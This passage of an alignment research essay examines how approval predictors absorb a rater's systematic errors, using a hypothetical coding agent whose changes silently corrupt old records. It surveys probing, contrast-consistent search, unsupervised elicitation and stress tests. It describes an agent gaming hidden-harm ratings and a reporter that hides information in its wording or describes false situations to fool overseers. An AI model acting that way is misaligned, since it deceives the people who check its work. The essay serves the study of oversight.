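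Research ideas provide an example with real outcomes. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Other experts reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes the change in scores. The overall rating fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and by 0.63 for human ones. Before the work was done, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective, rating them 6.00 against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterward, the effectiveness ratings were 4.13 for AI ideas and 4.78 for human ones. This final difference is not statistically significant, but the larger fall for AI ideas is.

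Language models have improved since then, so the size of the fall is probably out of date. The pattern still matters for checks because experts overrated the AI's ideas more than they overrated people's. A predictor trained on the first set of ratings would have learned to favor the AI's ideas for an advantage that disappeared once people tried them.

### Consequences that nobody sees

Delaying a rating helps only if the rater eventually sees the harm. In the shopping study, customers who bought nothing never found out whether they had passed up a suitable product, so their second rating added no information. Lang and colleagues discuss the robot hand, which evaluators saw from a single angle. Watching longer from that angle would not have shown them that the hand was empty.

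Silence can make a mistaken rating worse. Suppose that damage to old records has an even chance of coming to light within a year. Hugh initially thinks there is a one-in-eight chance that the change corrupts them. If a year passes without a complaint, he should lower that chance to

$$\frac{\tfrac18\times\tfrac12}{\tfrac18\times\tfrac12+\tfrac78}=\frac1{15}$$

and his rating rises from 8 to about 8.5. For corrupting changes whose damage comes to light, his rating falls to 1. His average error on corrupting changes falls from 7 points to about 3.7, but his error on the ones that stay hidden grows.

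If Arthur chooses changes by the rating they are predicted to get after a year, a change that damages records nobody opens scores better than one whose damage customers notice at once. Rating changes in hindsight can also restore the incentive that Farquhar and colleagues' step-by-step design removes. Some consequences also come to light too late to be useful. By the time Hugh learns about the dates, the company may have overwritten its last good backup.

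### Experts and AI assistance

A database engineer could spot the date problem without waiting a year, but expert time is expensive. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a set of test cases for reward models, offered experts $250 an hour and had three of them judge each item. If three engineers at that rate spent an hour on each of Hugh's 500 checks, it would cost $375,000, and only ten of the checks would involve the corrupted dates.

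Experts may also disagree with each other. Baldo and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language models' responses, even with a shared scoring guide. The review of research ideas shows that experts can make the same mistake as one another when they don't know the outcome.

Sometimes a developer has a useful expert judgment and doesn't act on it. Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, some of its expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had only a few vague impressions from these testers, but it had many user ratings, which were easy to average. Its other tests looked good and the users who tried the model liked it, so it released the update. It later said that this was the wrong decision.

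A related mistake is to test a predictor against the judgments of the people who trained it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls this "perilous", because it shows only that the model has fitted those judgments, not that they capture what the developers care about. Even a few checks by the database engineer would test Hugh's predictor better than more checks by Hugh.

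AI assistance could make expert-quality checks cheaper. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite verdicts and a person decides between them. One might defend Arthur's change while the other points out the old date format and asks Hugh to open a record from the early years, which he can judge in a minute. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) cites experiments by Khan and colleagues in which judges whom the researchers had deliberately put at a disadvantage reached better verdicts when the debaters were more persuasive. That is encouraging, because more persuasive debaters might have misled the judges more. But a debate can reveal the fault only if one of the debaters knows about it, and Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers relied too much on an AI assistant that showed them its verdict.

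AI critics can also look for faults without human help. Baldo and colleagues had a language model read 32 of the counseling model's replies every five training steps and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. A second model then applied the penalties to every reply. Late in training, quality on the counseling test averaged 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without them, although the reward model's score was slightly lower with the penalties.

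This kind of critic finds habits that recur across many replies, such as opening with "Okay" or asking several questions at once. It would be less likely to find one unusual change that damages old records. The researchers also used language models to score the counseling test, so the experiment doesn't show that the critic noticed anything an expert would have missed.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

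A company with a fixed budget has to choose between Hugh's quick ratings and fewer thorough ones. Mallen and Belrose measured this trade-off on yes-or-no questions with known answers. Their cheap labels came from a small language model and cost a tenth as much as correct ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the cheap labels, then on the correct ones. The table gives the best accuracy they found at each budget, averaged over three datasets.

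| Budget, in correct labels | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only cheap labels worked best with a small budget, buying only correct labels worked best with a large one, and a mixture worked best in between. At a budget of 257, buying nine cheap labels for every correct one splits the money about evenly between the two. Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On a test of general knowledge, 256 correct labels were enough to bring out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew, while even 1,024 didn't reliably do so for a smaller model.

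These results may overstate the value of cheap labels. The small model's mistakes were partly haphazard, and the larger model could learn the task despite them, but Hugh's mistakes are all in the same direction. Suppose the company can afford either 1,000 quick checks or 100 thorough ones, and 2% of changes corrupt old dates. The quick checks would include 20 mistaken ratings, which would count 85 bits against the informed rule. The thorough checks would include two correct ratings of such changes, which would count 8.5 bits in its favor, but they would give the predictor only a tenth as many corrections on everything else.

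Choosing what to check can matter more than the number of checks. If the company suspected changes to stored data and a fifth of those were corrupting, 100 thorough checks of such changes would gain the informed rule 85 bits. But the usual ways of choosing what to check aren't designed to find rater error. Mallen and Belrose first trained a model on less reliable labels, then used correct labels for the questions where it was least certain. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of 257 and made no difference at the other budgets in the table. Christiano and colleagues trained several predictors and asked people about the clips on which the predictors disagreed most, which made results worse on some tasks. If every predictor confidently predicts that Hugh will give the corrupting change an 8, neither method will select it.

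Mallen and Belrose also assume that someone can supply a correct label at some price. They note that it's unclear how far their results carry over to cases that are hard even for human experts.

### Learning from overturned ratings

Thorough checks produce something that ordinary ratings don't, which is a record of how people change their minds. In a discussion under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, one participant proposed learning from that record. Each situation would get a familiarity score, which is high when people fully and quickly understand what is going on. The learning method would treat ratings in three ways:

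- In highly familiar situations, it takes people's ratings as accurate.
- In moderately familiar ones, it has examples where people thought carefully and decided that their first rating was wrong.
- In unfamiliar ones, it assumes that some ratings are wrong in ways that even careful thought wouldn't reveal, and tries to identify them by extending the pattern from the moderately familiar cases.

The participant argued that such a system shouldn't simply converge on human approval, because it starts from the assumption that approval is sometimes wrong.

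How well this works depends on what the system learns from the overturned ratings. Suppose Hugh reviews his old ratings with a restored backup. His ratings of familiar changes stay the same, but his ratings of moderately familiar ones fall by 2 points on average. A system that learned only this trend might subtract 4 points from unfamiliar changes. The corrupting change would drop from 8 to 4, below the dull change that Hugh rates 6. But the safe tidy change would also drop to 4, although it deserves a 9. Arthur would become more cautious but no better at telling the two tidy changes apart.

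A more useful lesson would be that Hugh overrates changes that rewrite stored data the tests don't cover. A predictor that learned this could correct its score for a new change of that kind without waiting for Hugh to reconsider. But the overturned ratings fit both a rule that outputs what is true of the change and a rule that outputs what Hugh would conclude after restoring a backup. These rules differ whenever a change has a fault that a restored backup wouldn't reveal.

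Another participant's main objection was that the system needs a good prior over the correct judgments to extrapolate correctly to cases where no feedback is possible even in principle. It isn't clear what "correct" means in those cases, since nobody can have a person think about them for 500 years. The first participant replied that people know some features of likely failures, such as answers presented in a seductive way, and that a system should be able to use this knowledge.

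Another suggestion in the discussion was that developers could make up bad actions that the predictor wrongly scores highly and add them to the training data with very low ratings. The person who suggested this admitted that it doesn't quite work as stated. It assumes that developers can find such actions about as well as the AI system can, and it covers only the weaknesses they find.

Part of the proposal would be easy to test. Shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study rated the same conversation before and after learning the outcome, and experts rated the same research ideas before and after someone carried them out. Researchers could learn a correction from some products or research topics and see whether it predicts the overturned ratings in others. A good result would show that corrections carry over to new subjects where people eventually learn the outcome, but it wouldn't show whether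 they carry over to cases where people never learn it.

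## Getting the predictor to use what it knows

Better checks help only if someone eventually finds out what an action did. Another approach leaves Hugh's ratings alone and changes how the predictor learns. It assumes that the underlying model already represents the fact that the change will corrupt old dates, so training only has to make the predictor's output reflect that fact instead of the 8 that Hugh would probably give. The confidence loss and anchoring, which limit how far flawed labels can move a student, rely on a similar assumption. Other methods look for the model's own judgment directly, either in its internal activity or in labels it generates.

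### Linear probes

A language model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at every layer. Researchers can record the list at one layer, usually for the last token, and fit a simple formula to it called a *linear probe*:

$$p(x)=\sigma\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x)+b\big)$$

Here φ(*x*) is the list of activations for the text *x*, θ is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. We can think of θ as a direction in the space of activations. A text's score depends on how far its activations lie along that direction. Fitting a probe doesn't change the language model.

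If there are labeled examples, logistic regression adjusts θ until the probe gives high probabilities to true texts and low ones to false texts. A cruder method sets θ to the average activation of the true texts minus the average activation of the false ones.

Hugh's company could train a probe on statements such as "this change leaves old records intact", labeled true or false for changes he can judge. But a direction that tracks what Hugh would believe would fit those labels just as well as one that tracks what is true. Clymer and colleagues had mixed results with methods that read internal activity after training on labels like these.

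### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find the direction for truth without labels. They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". Exactly one version in each of these *contrast pairs* is true. The most obvious difference between the versions is the last word, so the researchers removed it by subtracting the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and likewise for "No". Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), then fits a probe that minimizes

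$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+)-(1-p(x_i^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big)$$

where *x*ᵢ⁺ and *x*ᵢ⁻ are the "Yes" and "No" versions of question *i*. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards it for giving one of the versions a probability near zero. If the probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it outputs 0.5 twice, the loss is 0.25.

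Reversing every answer a probe gives leaves its loss unchanged, so we can't tell from a low loss which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave higher accuracy, which requires correct labels, though they also describe a method that in principle doesn't need them.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets. The same models averaged 67.2% when the researchers asked them directly, and probes trained on correct labels averaged 83.7%. In another test, the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the CCS probe stayed accurate on that model, going from 82.1% to 83.8%.

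But other properties besides truth also come in contradictory pairs. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, let *h* be 1 if a question mentions a dog and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs *h* for the "Yes" version and 1 − *h* for the "No" version makes both terms of the loss zero. Which property the probe finds depends on inductive bias.

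Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about whether movie reviews were positive. CCS then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, and many of its probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompts instead included a character called Alice's opinion of each review, the probes' classifications matched her opinions, although the probes may only have detected whether her word matched the answer at the end. In a subtler version, the prompt said that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers about companies but classified other topics well.

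Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency tests to have the same weakness, because a language model can simulate people whose beliefs are also consistent. "Hugh would approve of this change" and "Hugh would disapprove of it" contradict each other just as "the change is safe" and "the change is unsafe" do, so consistency alone can't distinguish informed approval from reported approval.

### Wrong answers for Bob

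Probes did better in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. Each answers correctly if the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes systematic mistakes if "Bob" does. For example, when the prompt contains "Bob", the models accept addition results whose first digit is one too high and treat the most populous city in a region as its capital.

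In the main test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset, and applied them to Bob's hard ones, the hardest quarter. They measured the chance that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers reached 0.53 on his hard questions, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions reached 0.87. The best of the seven methods reached 0.79, which closed about 75% of the gap between those two results. It closed 89% of the gap when the questions didn't also get harder.

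| Probing method | Gap recovered, fitted on Alice's easy questions | Gap recovered, fitted on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% | not tested |
| Difference in averages on contrast pairs | 72% | not tested |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| Direction in which contrast pairs vary most | 54% | 36% |

The last two methods find a direction without labels, so they could in principle learn from the hard questions too. But they did much worse when Mallen and colleagues included those questions. The choice of layer also mattered, since probes on middle layers tended to track the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked whatever answer the model was about to give.

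The researchers also tested a way to flag suspicious answers without deciding what the right answer is. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual their outputs were on new questions. With the best probes, one of Bob's hard questions scored as more unusual than one of Alice's about 95% of the time. Hugh's company could use these scores to decide which changes to check thoroughly.

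Bob's mistakes follow a pattern, as Hugh's do, so it is encouraging that the correct answers remained readable. But fine-tuning had also trained these models to answer correctly whenever Alice's name appeared. A predictor trained only on Hugh's ratings is never trained to give correct answers about the changes he misjudges, so its knowledge of them may be harder to find.

### Labels that predict each other

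Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a dataset itself and then fine-tune it on those labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels *D* with the highest score

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

Each term in the sum measures how well the model predicts one label *y*ᵢ after seeing all the other labeled examples. *I(D)* counts contradictions, such as calling A better than B and B better than A, and α sets the balance between the sum and *I(D)*.

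Suppose two of the claims are that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests. If one is labeled "true", the model will predict "true" for the other, because both fit its concept of harmlessness. The dataset also includes the reversed claims, so labeling every claim "true" would make the labels easy to predict but contradictory.

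Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the result if the score rises, and sometimes even if the score falls, though it does the latter less often as the search goes on.

On a dataset of chat preferences, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters agreed with the majority of four human judges 68.0% of the time after training on its own labels, and 65.5% of the time after training on individual people's labels. When the task was to guess which of two blog posts a man wrote, people were right 60% of the time. With ICM, the model was right about 80% of the time, the same as with correct labels.

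Wen and colleagues then trained reward models on 5,000 pairs of responses. ICM's labels gave slightly better results than the human labels Anthropic uses in production when the model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, but worse results on average with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers still used the Sonnet reward model trained on ICM's labels to train a chat assistant. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. But the scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they measure predicted approval and could reflect that model's mistakes.

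ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the better poem was defined as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, since nothing in the task description indicated that the sun mattered. Similarly, ICM might find that corrupting records is bad, but not that Hugh's company cares more about its oldest customers than its newest.

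Much of ICM's success may also have simpler causes. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put randomly labeled examples in the prompt. This alone closed 53–93% of the gap between giving no examples and giving many correctly labeled ones, perhaps because it showed the model what kind of answer to give. With more than ten times as much training data, correct labels raised accuracy by about another 10 points, while the simple methods usually gained nothing or collapsed.

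Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. On the chat preferences, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before ICM had finished labeling 256 examples. Someone with correct labels could have stopped it before the accuracy fell, but ICM is meant to work without correct labels.

### Tests with a more prominent wrong answer

Most of these results come from datasets in which truth, or the quality the researchers wanted, is one of the most prominent differences between examples. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets in which it isn't. They gave each method hard examples without labels, easy examples with labels, or both. The easy examples were just questions about which of two numbers was larger. Instead of ICM, they used a method that needs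 less compute and repeatedly puts the model's own answers back into its prompt as examples.

In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a grade-school math problem. The researchers picked one of the two solutions at random and added a distraction in its favor. When the prompt said that a professor had given the same answer, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. With extra exclamation points, question marks and periods, most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy. When the researchers rewrote the solution in the past or future tense, most stayed within 2 points.

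Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three features to the model. That is plausible, but they infer salience from the results, so a developer can't use the explanation to predict which feature will cause trouble. The professor's opinion is the most worrying of the three for an approval predictor, because it is much like a rater's opinion.

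Another test used political statements that were either true or false and leaned either left or right, with truth and leaning uncorrelated. When the question was about political leaning, every method's answers mostly matched the leaning. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched political leaning better than truth, and the exceptions were methods that combined many probes.

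These combinations, or *ensembles*, add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes in the hope that some track the truth. One version reverses any probe that disagrees with the rest more than half the time. Another gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy labeled examples. Ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the activations avoided tracking political leaning but failed on a similar test with online comments. The prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but the ensembles' answers tracked whether it was toxic at least as closely as whether it was explicit.

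Canavan and colleagues also trained single probes on both the CCS loss for the hard examples and the correct labels for the easy ones. The labels were meant to rule out directions unrelated to truth, but this didn't work reliably either. A fix from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar contrast pairs and normalizes each group separately to remove distracting features, but it made little difference to the results with the professor.

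CCS also did much worse when every solution in the training data was correct than when correct and wrong solutions were evenly mixed. Oddly, it did as well or better when every solution was wrong. Most of Arthur's changes may be fine, which would put Hugh's company closer to the all-correct case.

The last test mixed math solutions with political claims that have no factual answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and undecided about the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured this by

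$$\text{relative confidence}=\frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

where *G* is the set of scores for math solutions, *P* is the set for political claims, and μ is the average of each set. Relative confidence is 50% if the two sets have the same distribution, and 100% if every political claim gets the average math score. Some methods were good at ranking the math solutions, but none reached 60%. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, the researchers say that the method of feeding answers back into the prompt ended up calling every liberal answer correct. A predictor with this fault might confidently score a change on which two well-informed engineers disagree.

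The experiments used Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, so the exact losses are probably out of date. But the problem is unlikely to be specific to Llama, because Farquhar and colleagues had found probes that followed a character's opinion in quite different models. Canavan and colleagues also left out methods that fine-tune the model, including weak-to-strong training.

### Making answers useful to another AI

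Developers could change the training objective so that imitating the rater no longer scores well, instead of searching a finished model. The Alignment Research Center collected 197 proposals for doing this in the guarded diamond example. One idea was to reward answers that vary while the camera footage stays the same. It received only an honorable mention, because a reporter could get that reward by varying its answers at random.

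A related proposal that did win prizes rewards the reporter when its answers are useful to a second AI. The second AI uses them for a task such as reconstructing the forecasting model's internal state. An honest description of the vault should help a great deal, while answers that vary at random should be much harder to use.

The reporter could still encode information in its wording, for example by writing "secure" in some situations and "safe" in others. Developers can prevent this by allowing only a few answers and checking that they are consistent. But a reporter might then describe a false situation that fits the footage and encode the information in details the footage leaves open, such as whether someone tampered with the camera. The second AI could learn the code and do its task well, while a person who took the answers literally would be wrong about the diamond. The Alignment Research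 Center isn't sure that a reporter could always do this efficiently, but it can imagine cases where one could.

In the software example, suppose the predictor gives 8.1 to changes that corrupt old dates and 8.0 to similar changes that don't. A second AI could use these scores to tell the two kinds apart perfectly, but Arthur would submit the kind that corrupts dates.

*ELK Proposal* tries to make honesty useful in another way, by having the forecasting model do part of its thinking through a simulated person, who can presumably help more if they know what is going on. The post gives a counterexample from Evan Hubinger, in which the model shows the simulated person what extra, imaginary cameras would record. This information is accurate and helpful in training, but an intruder could fool those cameras too.

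*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* uses raters of different quality, tells the model how good the oversight behind each training example was, and then asks for the judgment of an ideal evaluator. Hugh's company could label his ratings "ten minutes", "one day" and "with a restored backup", and ask the predictor for a rating based on better oversight than all three. The Alignment Research Center had received similar ideas and saw two ways they could fail. If the training data has no quality labels, the model might learn to imitate an evaluator who is better than any in the data but still misses some tampering. If the data has labels, the model might treat one it has never seen as, for example, a data-entry error, and predict the rating that would accompany such an error.

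### Tests for cases that nobody can label

If one of these methods fails on changes that nobody can judge, nobody will notice. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method for catching AI systems that secretly break the law could seem fine until it failed catastrophically. Evidence that a method works has to come from cases where someone knows the answer but doesn't include it in what the method is given.

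An outside engineer could test a method by writing pairs of changes that look the same to Hugh, where one change in each pair damages data in a way that shows up only when someone restores a backup. A method that works would score the damaging change near 1 and the safe one near 9, while an ordinary predictor of Hugh's ratings would give both about 8. The test should measure accuracy on the changes Hugh gets wrong. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure, because if he misjudges only 2% of ordinary changes, a method that copies him is right 98% of the time.

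The developers would have to settle every detail before seeing the answers, including which layer to use, which direction counts as "true", when to stop training and how to word the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues got better results on questions about common misconceptions when the prompt told the model to take the questions literally, but without labels they would have had no principled reason to choose that prompt.

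A linear probe trained on the engineer's answers could also test whether the model contains the information that any method would need. If the probe can't separate the damaging changes from the safe ones, the model may not represent the difference, or may represent it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The company could test a method without knowing any correct answers by adding "looks fine to me" to the description of a change picked at random. The comment doesn't alter what the code does, so a method that reports what the code does should give the same score with and without it. This test can expose a bad method even on changes that no engineer understands. Passing is weaker evidence, because a method that predicts Hugh's ratings would also pass if it ignored such comments.

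Engineers can plant only the faults they think of, and developers may end up fixing only the weaknesses in a particular test. One participant in a discussion under Shrivastava and colleagues' post wrote that they would be "pretty excited" about a method that solved 90% of the problem across realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people.

The company could also record the method's scores for real changes and wait. Some changes will turn out to have faults that every engineer missed. If the method had given low scores to those changes but not to most of the safe ones, it would have detected something that no available rater could have pointed out.
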